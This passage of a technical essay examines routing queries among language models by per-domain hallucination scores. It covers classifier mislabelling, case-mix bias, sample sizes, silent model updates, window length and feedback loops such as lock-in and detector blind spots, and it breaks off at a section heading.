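Even if the hospital's detector never made a mistake, a medical score could still send questions to the wrong model. It summarises all the questions the classifier labelled "medicine", and the model may have changed during the period the score covers. Separate scores for each domain would also be unnecessary for routing if one model had the lowest hallucination rate in every domain.

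### Do rankings differ between domains?

Hallucination rates vary by domain. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), models invented 26.6 percent of their references in language processing and AI, 39.4 percent in biomedical research and 50.1 percent in structural engineering, where less of the literature is freely available online. But separate scores for each domain help a router choose between models only if the models rank differently from one domain to another, which wouldn't be the case if every model just did worse in structural engineering.

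*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model configurations on law, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. The models had to cite sources over three turns of conversation, and a judge with web search checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. In coding, the judge looked for packages and functions that don't exist. The models ranked similarly in every domain. The rank correlation calculated from the published rates (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation) is about 0.91 between law and medicine, 0.89 between law and coding, and 0.79 between medicine and coding.

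There were still some large reversals, most clearly between the two configurations with web search:

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

Using Opus for everything gives an average hallucination rate of 30.2 percent. Switching to GPT-5.2 for coding lowers it to 26.9 percent, and no other switch among the 17 configurations helps. The average is rough because the coding figures count whole responses and the others count single claims. HaluGate would probably miss this gain because Sentinel exempts most programming requests.

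Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions on five subjects and found no clear dependence on subject. Whether a question was about something obscure or something invented mattered more, because models more often declined to answer about invented things. But with only 50 questions per category, the test could easily have missed differences of 10 percentage points.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models and found more specialisation. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. However, the index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model can lead by giving more right answers as well as by giving fewer wrong ones.

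These two qualities can differ widely. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, but two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8 percent. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, so a model that gets few questions right can still have a low rate if it declines to answer most of the others.

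Small models may specialise more. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) tested how models call software tools and found similar hallucination rates on general tasks for Qwen 2.5 0.5B (20.0 percent) and Llama 3.1 8B (21.7 percent). In finance, the rates were 17.4 percent for Qwen and 61.3 percent for Llama. An operator running such models has much more to gain from domain scores than one choosing among the strongest models.

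A domain can also be too broad for a single score. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommended software packages that don't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented them less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Python (4.4 versus 5.1 percent) but more often in JavaScript (2.0 versus 1.7 percent), so a single "coding" cell would hide the reversal. Fronset, a company that sells routing based on its own quality scores, gives a more extreme example in *Scores You Can — and Cannot — Trust Yet* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 scored 8.38 out of 10 for labelling existing groups of topics but 1.02 for discovering the themes in a collection of texts. *Key Findings*, from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, likewise describes agents' reliability as highly dependent on the type of task. For the hospital, "summarise a patient record" might be a more useful cell than "medicine".

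### What is in a "business" cell?

The domain labels come from a classifier that makes many mistakes. vLLM Semantic Router's *bug* (2026), an issue opened in March, reports a test in which the classifier was 78.2 percent accurate on 14,042 MMLU questions. An earlier figure of about 82 percent came from questions the classifier had seen in training. The 78.2 percent figure may also be too high, because the training set, MMLU-Pro, reuses many MMLU questions.

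The classifier recognised 94.4 percent of law questions and 85.5 percent of health questions, but only 53.8 percent of philosophy questions and 46.5 percent of business questions. Its accuracy also depended on wording, which matters because a nurse in a hurry is more likely to type "max paracetamol adult" than a question worded as in an exam. On a separate set of 994 queries, nearly all hand-written, accuracy was 74.5 percent for academic wording, 65.8 percent for fragments of a few words and 60.0 percent for conversational wording.

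The router can compress long prompts before classifying them, which adds another source of error. The domain label stayed the same after compression only 68.2 percent of the time. vLLM Semantic Router multiplies this by the classifier's 78.2 percent accuracy to estimate an effective accuracy of about 53 percent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the two kinds of error are independent and that a changed label is never correct.

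Mislabelled requests pull a score towards the model's rate in other domains. If only 60 percent of the requests in a "business" cell are about business, and a model hallucinates on 10 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest, its score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 percent. A second model that hallucinates on 5 percent of the business requests and 9 percent of the rest would score 6.6 percent. The two models look almost equal, although the first is twice as likely to hallucinate on an actual business request.

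The 60 percent in this example is an assumption. The March test measured how many business questions received the right label, but the purity of a cell also depends on how many requests wrongly received the "business" label. Suppose the classifier gives that label to 46.5 percent of business requests and 2 percent of all others. The cell is then 55 percent pure if 5 percent of the traffic is about business, and 96 percent pure if half of it is, even though the classifier misses most business requests in both cases. The issue includes a request that whoever improves the classifier also report false positives, which would make it possible to estimate purity.

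Wrong labels matter less than these figures suggest, because the router will use the same classifier on future requests. A score of 6.8 percent predicts how the model will do on requests that the classifier calls "business", as long as the mix of those requests stays the same. If a new application raises the share of correctly labeled requests in the cell to 80 percent, the first model's rate becomes 8.4 percent and the second's 5.8 percent, though neither model has changed. Replacing the classifier, even with a better one, can also shift the rates, which would make the old scores less useful.

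### Easy and hard requests

Even if every label is correct, differences in case mix can reverse a ranking, as they did when model A received most of the hard medical questions. In this example, the strong model's score is nearly twice the weak one's for the same reason:

| | Rate on easy requests | Rate on hard requests | Share of hard requests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2% | 10% | 80% | 8.4% |
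| Weak model | 3% | 20% | 10% | 4.7% |

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the five models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned. The rate varied more with the source of the prompts. Across all models, it ranged from 2.3 percent for one set of Stack Overflow prompts to 5.4 percent for one set written by a language model. When Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy, most models' index scores fell, although the models had not changed.

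Conversation length also affects the hallucination rate. In tasks where Fan and colleagues required citations, models hallucinated more in later turns, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell as the requests became narrower. If the hospital uses model A for long consultations and model B for single questions, A's medical score will probably be worse for that reason alone.

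The usual remedy is to calculate a hallucination rate for each level of difficulty, then average those rates using the same mix of difficulty levels for every model. With half easy and half hard requests, the strong model's adjusted score is 6 percent and the weak model's is 11.5 percent, which restores the correct order. But the adjustment needs enough verdicts at each level. Of 1,000 verdicts on the weak model, only 100 would be for hard requests. If 20 of those were hallucinations, the 95 percent interval for the model's rate on hard requests would run from about 13 to 29 percent.

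The adjustment also needs a reliable measure of difficulty. Suppose the intensive care unit always uses the strong model, whatever the router's difficulty signal, and the signal is wrong for 20 percent of easy requests and 20 percent of hard ones. The rates become:

| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 6.0% | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| Weak model | 3.5% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

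The weak model now looks better at both difficulty levels, because half of the strong model's "easy" requests are really hard, compared with 3 percent of the weak model's.

Adjusting for the same faulty signal would make the comparison fair if the router had divided the requests using only that signal, because each model's "easy" requests would then contain the same proportion of hard ones. An operator should therefore adjust for the signals the router used, as recorded at the time, and watch for anything else that affects which model gets a request. A more accurate difficulty rating made later can't replace those records.

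### How many verdicts are enough?

A standard approximation for the number of verdicts needed from each of two models, with hallucination rates p₁ and p₂, is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from two common requirements for the test. It should report a difference only 5 percent of the time when the models are equally good, and 80 percent of the time when they differ by the stated amount. The last column of the table assumes 30 checked answers a day from each model.

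| True rates | Verdicts per model | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% and 2% | about 100 | 3 to 4 days |
| 12% and 8% | about 880 | 1 month |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 | 7 weeks |
| 3% and 2% | about 3,800 | 4 months |

The 12 and 2 percent in Chen and colleagues' example are easy to tell apart. Their window of 1,000 verdicts is too short to separate 5 from 3 percent by this standard, and two good models could well be closer than that.

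A router doesn't always need this much certainty. With 1,000 verdicts per model, the 3 percent model has the lower score about 99 percent of the time, and with 100 per model, about 75 percent of the time. If the models' hallucination rates are close, choosing the wrong one does little harm. An operator who wants fewer hallucinations on average can therefore act on weaker evidence than one who has to justify removing a model from medical work.

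The top-ranked model's score is less trustworthy when there are many models. If ten models all have a true hallucination rate of 5 percent and 100 verdicts each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 2 percent on average. By luck alone, one model would seem to hallucinate less than half as often as its rivals.

Many published comparisons are also too small to rank models by domain. Jackson and colleagues released a tenth of their questions, about 100 per domain on average, and warned that only the overall results from this set are reliable. Fronset ranks a model on a task only if the 95 percent interval for its average score extends at most 0.2 points either way on a 10-point scale. The company reports that 8,401 of 11,284 model-task pairs, or 74 percent, were too uncertain to rank. The pairs it ranked averaged about 83 judgements each. With 83 yes-or-no verdicts and a hallucination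 rate of 5 percent, the margin of error would be almost 5 percentage points, about as large as the rate.

Pooling can help by using evidence from other cells. Suppose model D hallucinates on 4 percent of requests overall, but has only ten verdicts in law, one of them "hallucinated", for a raw score of 10 percent. If the router's Beta formula counts the overall rate as 100 imaginary verdicts, four of them "hallucinated", D's score in law is (4 + 1)/(100 + 10), or 4.5 percent. With 40 hallucinations in 400 legal answers, it would be 44/500, or 8.8 percent, because the 400 real verdicts would outweigh the 100 imaginary ones.

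The right number of imaginary verdicts depends on how much a model's true rates vary between domains. If those rates have mean m and standard deviation s, the number is m(1 − m)/s² − 1. With a mean of 4 percent, the number is about 95 if the standard deviation is 2 percentage points and about 380 if it is 1 point. The operator has to estimate the standard deviation from cells that already have plenty of verdicts.

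Pooling can also account for domain difficulty. If most models hallucinate twice as often in law as elsewhere, D's estimated rate in law should start at about 8 percent. With ten models and fourteen domains, this requires one number for each model's overall reliability and one for each domain's difficulty, instead of 140 separate rates. The similar rankings in Fan and colleagues' test suggest that these starting points would usually be reasonable.

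But pooling also hides exceptions, which are the main reason to keep separate cells. In the same test, DeepSeek Reasoner ranked eleventh of 17 in law and last in coding. A pooled coding score would at first have made it look better at coding than it was, and correcting the score would have taken many bad coding answers. Pooling is most useful for preventing hasty changes in cells with little data, but identifying a specialist still requires verdicts from the cell itself.

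### Models that change under the same name

Waiting for more verdicts helps only if the model stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek listed these in its release notes, but an operator who kept calling "deepseek-chat" would have pooled verdicts on different models. At 30 verdicts a day, a window of 1,000 covers about 33 days. With a release about every two months, the window would contain verdicts on more than one version over half the time.

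An alias is a model name that moves from one version to the next. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied also offer identifiers with a date or version, which are better for keeping scores. Only two publish a central list of the version each alias currently points to. Even a fixed version can behave differently over time, because the provider can change the system prompt, a safety filter or the numerical precision at which the model runs.

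In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. These probabilities normally fluctuate around a stable average, so a large, sudden shift suggests that the provider has changed something. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a fleet of ten endpoints would have eight or nine changes a year.

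The risk differed between providers. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. A hospital that runs open-weight models on its own machines avoids this problem because it decides when to update them.

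An operator can't be sure that an endpoint serves the model it names. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested services that resell access to models by asking questions at the edge of each model's knowledge, where the model gives characteristic answers, including the same wrong ones every time. Seven of 28 endpoints gave answers that were statistically inconsistent with the models they were supposed to serve. The audit costs about $0.67 even for GPT-6 Astra.

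There is much less evidence about how often these changes affect hallucination rates. Chauvin and colleagues' method can detect a single step of extra training, which may make no practical difference, and it can't show whether the answers got better or worse. Chen and colleagues mention a frontier model that silently fell to mid-tier quality in March 2026, but they don't name it or cite a source. Three incidents in 2025, in which xAI's Grok ran on X with altered instructions, are better documented. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. The incidents show that behaviour can change overnight, but they don't provide before-and-after hallucination rates.

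Changes to the detector can also move scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that graded three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores on its overall index of about ten tests changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. The top of the ranking stayed the same.

### How long should the window be?

A score computed over a short window reflects changes sooner but is less precise than one computed over a long window. The table shows this trade-off for a cell with 30 verdicts a day. The third column gives the probability that a model with a 3 percent hallucination rate scores better than one with a 5 percent rate. The last column shows how long a model's score takes to pass that of a rival at 5 percent after the model's rate suddenly rises from 2 to 8 percent.

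| Window | Margin of error at a 5% rate | Correct order, 3% and 5% | Delay after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 verdicts | ±4.3 points | 76% | 2 days |
| 200 verdicts | ±3.0 points | 85% | 3 days |
| 1,000 verdicts | ±1.4 points | 99% | 17 days |
| 5,000 verdicts | ±0.6 points | almost 100% | 12 weeks |

With a window of 1,000 verdicts, the delay would be ten hours for a shared router with 1,200 verdicts a day in the cell, and more than five months with three a day. Chen and colleagues' fixed window therefore suits some cells much better than others.

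If a model's true rate p drifts gradually and at random, the best window has a simple formula. Let v be the number of verdicts per day and σ the typical daily change in p. Sampling error contributes p(1 − p)/W to the squared error of a window of W verdicts, and outdated verdicts contribute σ²W/(3v). The total is lowest when:

W = √(3v × p(1 − p)) / σ

For a hallucination rate of 5 percent that typically drifts by about 1 percentage point a month, the best window is roughly 330 verdicts at 3 a day, 1,000 at 30 a day and 6,500 at 1,200 a day. The drift rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured it in live traffic. Even with the best window, a cell with 3 verdicts a day has a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a model at 3 percent from one at 5 percent.

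Model updates tend to be sudden, so detecting them is more useful than finding the perfect window. Chen and colleagues propose moving traffic automatically when a score is more than three standard deviations from its baseline. For a model with a 2 percent hallucination rate and a batch of 100 answers, it would take at least seven hallucinations to trigger the alarm. The alarm would catch a rise to 8 percent in about 70 percent of batches, but a rise to 4 percent in only 11 percent. It would also go off by chance in 0.4 percent of batches. With 140 such model-domain pairs, about every second round of checks would produce a false alarm.

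Tests like Chauvin and colleagues' can detect a change in a model without waiting for hallucinations. Theirs costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities it requires. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that requires only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts whose output shifts after even a tiny change in the model, and repeats them regularly. If either test detected a change, the hospital could retest the model and give less weight to its old verdicts.

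Suppose model B has 20 hallucinations in its last 1,000 medical answers when such a test detects a change. The hospital could keep the old 2 percent rate as a starting point but count it as only 50 verdicts, with one "hallucinated". If 8 of the next 100 answers contain hallucinations, B's new score is 9/150, or 6 percent. With the ordinary window of 1,000, the score would be about 2.6 percent.

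## Does routing on the scores corrupt them?

Even with a stable model and a window of the right length, a model's score depends on which questions the router sends it, and the router chooses by looking at the scores. This circularity can do damage in four ways:

- A good model can lose its traffic after an unlucky start.
- The score of an unused model can go out of date.
- A good score can bring a model harder questions, which then make it look worse.
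- The router can come to favour models whose hallucinations the detector misses.

### A good model with an unlucky start

Suppose the detector flags every hallucination and nothing else. Model A hallucinates on 4 percent of medical answers and model B on 6 percent. The detector first checks 20 answers from each model. After that, the router always picks the model with the lower share of flagged answers.

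In about 14 percent of runs, A starts with at least two flagged answers and more than B. If A has 2 in 20 (10 percent) and B has 1 in 20 (5 percent), the following happens:

1. The router sends the next question to B.
2. B collects more verdicts, and its score moves towards its true rate of 6 percent.
3. A gets no questions, so its score stays at 10 percent.
4. The router keeps choosing B, because 6 percent is still lower than 10 percent.

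B could lose its lead by hallucinating, for example, twice in its next nine answers. But in about 87 percent of the runs that start this way, B's score never rises above A's, and the router causes 20 extra hallucinations per 1,000 questions for as long as it operates.

A single flag usually does less lasting harm. If A starts with 1 flag in 20 and B with none, B gets the questions at first, but B's score eventually passes 5 percent and the router tries A again. A stays locked out only if its score is stuck above B's true rate.

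Routing corrects scores that are too low, but scores that are too high tend to persist. If B starts with no flags, its score of 0 percent brings it more questions, and the new verdicts reveal its true rate. A's score of 10 percent keeps it from getting the questions that would show the score is too high.

Now suppose the router sends 5 percent of questions to the model with the worse score, which is A. After A answers 40 more questions, its expected score is (2 + 0.04 × 40)/(20 + 40), or 6 percent, the same as B's. The router has to handle 800 questions to send A those 40, which takes about four weeks at 30 a day. If A had started with 3 flags in 20, it would need 90 new verdicts, which would take about two months.

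Once A leads, B gets the 5 percent of questions used for exploration, which adds about 1 hallucination per 1,000 questions. Without exploration, about 12 percent of runs get stuck on B from the start. Those runs have 20 more hallucinations per 1,000 questions, or 2.4 per 1,000 averaged over all runs. Exploration therefore prevents more hallucinations than it adds here, although the margin is modest. Waiting for 100 verdicts per model before using the scores also helps, by cutting the chance that A's score is worse than both B's score and B's true rate from 14 percent to about 7 percent.

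Economists have studied this kind of lock-in since at least 1974, when Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that can learn which of two prices earns more only by charging them. Even a shop that experiments as much as is profitable can settle on the wrong price forever, because eventually another experiment costs more than it is likely to bring in. The same reasoning applies to a router if the models' hallucination rates are stable and the router receives only the chosen model's result. Even a sensible routing rule can therefore cause lock-in if it gives less weight to future users than to present ones.

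*Adaptation as information restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named the pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The paper proposed the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that looks like aversion to risk or resistance to change. A router could likewise look biased toward established models when it has only stopped collecting evidence about new ones. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to learners who choose a disliked option less often but don't abandon it. This fits a router that divides traffic in proportion to the scores. An undeservedly poor score would still be corrected, but more slowly than an undeservedly good one.

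Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general result about such data. They measured rewards, for which higher is better, and showed that the average observed reward of each option tends to be below its true value. For hallucination rates, the direction is reversed, so every model's score is too high on average. Their proof requires two conditions:

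- If the router would choose a model with a poor record, it would also choose that model with a better record of the same length.
- When the router passes over a model, that model's record doesn't affect which of the others it picks.

Always picking the model with the lowest score meets both conditions. Upper-confidence rules, Thompson sampling and exploring with a fixed share of requests also meet them, so exploration can reduce the bias but doesn't remove it.

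Nie and colleagues' smallest example gives two options one trial each, then gives a third trial to the better performer. If models A and B have true hallucination rates of 4 and 6 percent and A wins ties, their formulas give average scores of 5.8 percent for A and 6.1 percent for B. Most of the gap disappears because A misses a second trial only if its first answer was a hallucination. In simulations with three options and 500 rounds, the best option's bias faded under an upper-confidence rule but persisted under a rule that always picked the option with the best average.

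This result is consistent with the earlier finding that the top-ranked of many models has a flattering score. Over many runs, any particular model's score is too high on average, but whichever model leads at a given moment has usually been lucky. The theorem assumes that each model's rate is fixed and its verdicts are independent, so it doesn't cover models that change.

### An old score on an unused model

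Chen and colleagues' window holds a model's latest 1,000 verdicts, however old they are. Each new verdict replaces the oldest, so the window stays the same when no new verdicts arrive.

Suppose model A hallucinated in 60 of its last 1,000 answers, or 6 percent, and model B has a steady rate of 4 percent, so the router sends everything to B. A's maker then releases an update that lowers A's true rate to 2 percent. Six months later, A's score is still 6 percent because it is based entirely on answers from the old version. The score was accurate when the router stopped using A, so the error didn't come from an unlucky sample.

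Exploration fixes this much more slowly than it fixes an unlucky start. Each new verdict lowers the number of hallucinations in A's window by 0.04 on average, so going from 60 to 40 takes 500 new verdicts. With 30 questions a day and 5 percent exploration, A gets one or two questions a day and needs about eleven months to catch up with B. On a shared router with 1,200 questions a day, it needs just over eight days. The unlucky model with 2 flags in 20 could recover after 40 new verdicts because it had few old ones to outweigh.

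Giving older verdicts less weight, as vLLM's July specification would, doesn't solve the problem by itself. With a half-life of 30 days, A's 60 hallucinations in 1,000 answers count as 7.5 in 125 after 90 days, which is still 6 percent. Only the router's prior changes the score. With the Beta(1, 19) prior used earlier, A's score is 5.9 percent after 90 days and approaches 5 percent as the old verdicts lose their weight. B's score is still lower, at 4 percent, so the router still doesn't choose A.

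The score does become more uncertain, and some routing rules act on that uncertainty. Once A's old verdicts count for almost nothing, the prior gives A a 54 percent chance of having a true rate below 4 percent. Thompson sampling would therefore send A about half of the questions until more verdicts came in. That may be too risky for drug doses, but an operator could send those trial questions through shadow evaluation or an offline test.

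An outdated good score does less lasting damage. If model C's hallucination rate was 1 percent last year and has since risen to 5 percent, the router will choose C and quickly collect the verdicts that correct its score. Until then, users get more hallucinations.

### Harder questions for the better model

Many operators want their most reliable model to handle the hardest questions. If the router uses reputation scores to choose that model, a model with a high score gets harder questions, and its score can then fall even though the model has not become less reliable.

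This example uses the earlier rates, where A hallucinates on 5 percent of easy questions and 15 percent of hard ones, and B on 6 and 20 percent. Half the questions are hard. The router sends the hard ones to the model with the better score and the easy ones to the other. Each week, it recalculates the scores using only that week's verdicts.

| | Hard questions go to | A's score | B's score | Overall rate |
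|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | both equally | 10% | 13% | 11.5% |
| Week 2 | A | 15% | 6% | 10.5% |
| Week 3 | B | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Week 4 | A | 15% | 6% | 10.5% |

In week 1 the scores rank the models correctly, so A gets the hard questions. That makes A look worse than B, so B gets the hard questions in week 3 and does badly. The models swap places every week, although neither has changed. Users get 20 more hallucinations per 1,000 questions in the weeks when B has the hard questions than in the weeks when A has them.

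A longer record calms the swings but doesn't lead to the best arrangement. Let f be the share of the time that A gets the hard questions. Over a long record, A's score is 5 + 10f percent and B's is 20 − 14f percent. The router switches whenever one passes the other, so they stay close to the point where they are equal:

5 + 10f = 20 − 14f, which gives f = 0.625

Both models then score 11.25 percent and seem equally good, and A receives the hard questions only 62.5 percent of the time. Always sending them to A would lower the overall rate to 10.5 percent.

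*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction rule is stable if retraining it on the data its use produces would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other rule would perform better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. A stable rule need not be optimal, as with the router that has settled at 62.5 percent.

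Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point under certain conditions. The measure of error must be smooth and curved enough to have one clear minimum, and a small change in the rule must cause only a small change in the data. Always choosing the model with the lower score violates the last condition, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in a score can send every hard question to a different model. Retraining may then never settle, as in the table.

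The routing would settle if it responded less strongly to the scores. Suppose that each week the router starts from an even split of the hard questions and, for each percentage point of difference between the weekly scores, moves 2 percent of them to the model with the better score, in exchange for easy ones. The swings then shrink by about half each week, whereas they would grow if the router moved more than about 4 percent per point. But at 2 percent, A ends up with only 54 percent of the hard questions, and the overall hallucination rate is 11.4 percent, barely better than with an even split. The cap on reputation's influence in vLLM's specification involves the same trade-off, because it limits the swings by limiting how much the router uses the models' records.

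The better remedy, described earlier, is to compare the models separately on easy and hard questions. A then leads on both, and its score doesn't fall when it gets more hard questions. But if A gets every hard question, the router has no recent evidence about how B would do on them.

Feedback also makes the usual margins of error too narrow. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that retrain on data shaped by their earlier versions, including a language-model router. An error in one round changes which data the system collects in the next, so it carries over into later estimates. Ordinary confidence regions account only for chance variation in the current round. In the experiments, these regions covered the result of a single round about as often as they should, but missed the system's eventual stable point much too often. For the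 hospital, an interval of 10 to 13 percent might be right for the questions A answered this month but miss the level where A's score eventually settles.

### Errors that the detector misses

With an imperfect detector, a model can get a low hallucination score by hallucinating less or by hallucinating in ways the detector misses. The router can't distinguish the two, so it rewards both.

Suppose A and B both hallucinate on 6 percent of answers, and the detector catches 90 percent of A's hallucinations and 60 percent of B's, with no false alarms.

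| | Flagged answers per 1,000 | Missed hallucinations per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 54 | 6 |
| Model B | 36 | 24 |
| Both, sharing traffic equally | 45 | 15 |

The router ranks B higher. When all the traffic moves to B, the true hallucination rate stays the same, but the flagged rate falls from 4.5 to 3.6 percent, which looks like a 20 percent improvement. If the hospital blocks flagged answers or adds a warning to them, its nurses are worse off, because they receive 24 unmarked hallucinations per 1,000 answers instead of 15.

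Exploration doesn't help here, because trying A again produces more verdicts at 5.4 percent, which strengthens the router's evidence that B is better. The problem also differs from what economists call the optimizer's curse, in which luck inflates the top model's score. More data reduce the effect of luck, but they don't reveal errors that the detector always misses. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) corrects for the optimizer's curse in estimates of how much an ideal router could gain.

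The effect can build up as models are replaced. Suppose the hospital tries a new model every few months and keeps whichever one has the lower score. A new model whose mistakes are harder to detect has an advantage until another arrives whose mistakes are even harder to detect. The detector's verdicts would become a steadily worse guide to true hallucination rates, even if nobody changed the detector.

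Some evidence suggests that a judge can give medical answers higher marks for polish. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) compared a judge's marks with the answer key for four Gemma 4 models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The judge gave full marks to 88.8 percent of the largest model's answers, though only 83.3 percent were right, and to 38.1 percent of the smallest model's, though 42.9 percent were right. Garg and Sagtani think the larger models' confident, well-organised medical prose raised the judge's marks even when the answer was wrong. The judge still ranked these two models correctly, but it exaggerated the gap between them. Between two models of similar accuracy, the same bias could determine which one receives the requests.

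To break this loop, the hospital needs the hand-labelled samples described earlier, including answers from models that now receive little traffic. Otherwise it will learn how many hallucinations the detector misses in B's answers, but not that the detector misses far fewer in A's.

### Does all the traffic end up with one model?

The best-known study of runaway feedback, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area is proportional to the number of crimes already recorded there, and any crime the officer finds adds to the record. If a visit finds crime 10 percent of the time in one area and 11 percent in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second area.

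They also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. When they compared two areas, the simulated police ended up patrolling only the first, which should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Including incidents reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

One assumption clearly carries over to routing, which is that nobody collects data where the system doesn't go. Three others don't:

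- The policing model counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits, so more visits alone make an area look worse. A reputation score divides flagged answers by checked answers.
- Finding a crime attracts more visits, whereas a flagged answer drives questions away.
- The aim in policing was to send patrols in proportion to crime. A router usually wants to send every question to the best model.

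Because of the last difference, concentration of traffic on one model doesn't prove that a router has failed. A router that divided questions in proportion to each model's total number of clean answers would behave like the policing model. A, with 96 percent clean answers, would eventually take all the traffic from B, with 94 percent. Users would benefit, but B's score would go out of date.

Ensign and colleagues correct the policing data by discarding records from each area in proportion to how often the police go there. If an area gets 90 percent of the visits, they drop 90 percent of the incidents found there. This method is related to the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier, and neither can supply data on a place that nobody visits or a model that nobody uses. In routing, the counterpart of residents' reports is offline testing, which provides evidence regardless of which models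 the router picks. User complaints don't qualify, because they concern only the models that answered.

Several studies from 2026 found strong concentration in real routers. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from a given benchmark to one model. The researchers measured this with an index that is about 0 if a question's source has no bearing on the choice of model and 1 if it fully determines the choice. In 13 of the 14 settings, the index was between 0.36 and 0.79. The vLLM Semantic Router, which Wang and colleagues had fitted to their own training questions, had the highest value.

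None of the 14 settings was more accurate than a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost. vLLM's router was 1 percentage point less accurate, which is within the margin of error, and the worst setting was 10.5 points less accurate. How hard a question was also had little effect on which model the routers chose, so the harder-questions loop would probably be weak in these routers unless an operator added a rule that sent hard questions to the model with the best score.

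*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found a different kind of concentration in RouterBench, which covers 11 models. As the budget increased, several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router that chose the cheapest of the equally good answers would have used GPT-4 for less than 20 percent of questions.

To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each router's predicted score for a model into the model's average over all questions and a part that varied with the question. They looked at choices between a cheap and an expensive model that would do equally well. Three types of router preferred the expensive model in 79 to 98 percent of these cases. Using only the averages, they preferred it in 93 to 99 percent, and using only the varying part, in 46 to 49 percent, which is close to chance. *The Routing Plateau* also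 found that routers rely mainly on a model's overall strength. A reputation score is a similar average, so it would favour the same model in every near-tie within a domain.

In a third case, the training labels caused the problem. Garg and Sagtani trained three routers to predict the smallest Gemma 4 model that could answer a question well enough for the judge. The correct label was the smallest model of all for 79.3 percent of the training examples, and the routers learned to choose it almost every time. Routers that received random numbers instead of information about the question did just as well, so the original three had learned little beyond which label was most common.

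On MedQA, one of these routers reached 39.2 percent, against a ceiling of about 83.3 percent. The two figures may come from different marking methods, since 39.2 is close to the judge's figure for the smallest model and 83.3 is the largest model's result by the answer key. The loss is large either way, because the smallest and largest models are 40 points apart by the answer key alone. Giving rare labels more weight in training made the router use all four models again, but its accuracy in predicting the label fell to 41.6 percent.

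None of this is evidence of a live reputation loop, because the routers in the last two studies learned from fixed tables of results and the commercial routers were tested on a fixed set of questions. Their concentration came from the way people trained or configured them, or from bad labels. The word "collapse" also has several meanings in this literature. In *Breaking the Tie*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use "routing collapse" to describe a router that does badly on new tasks because its training labels didn't distinguish real experts from models that happened to be right.

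If an operator added reputation scores to a router that already sent nearly all medical questions to one model, the other models would receive almost no medical verdicts. Their scores would be vulnerable to lock-in and staleness from the start.

### Has anyone tested the loop directly?

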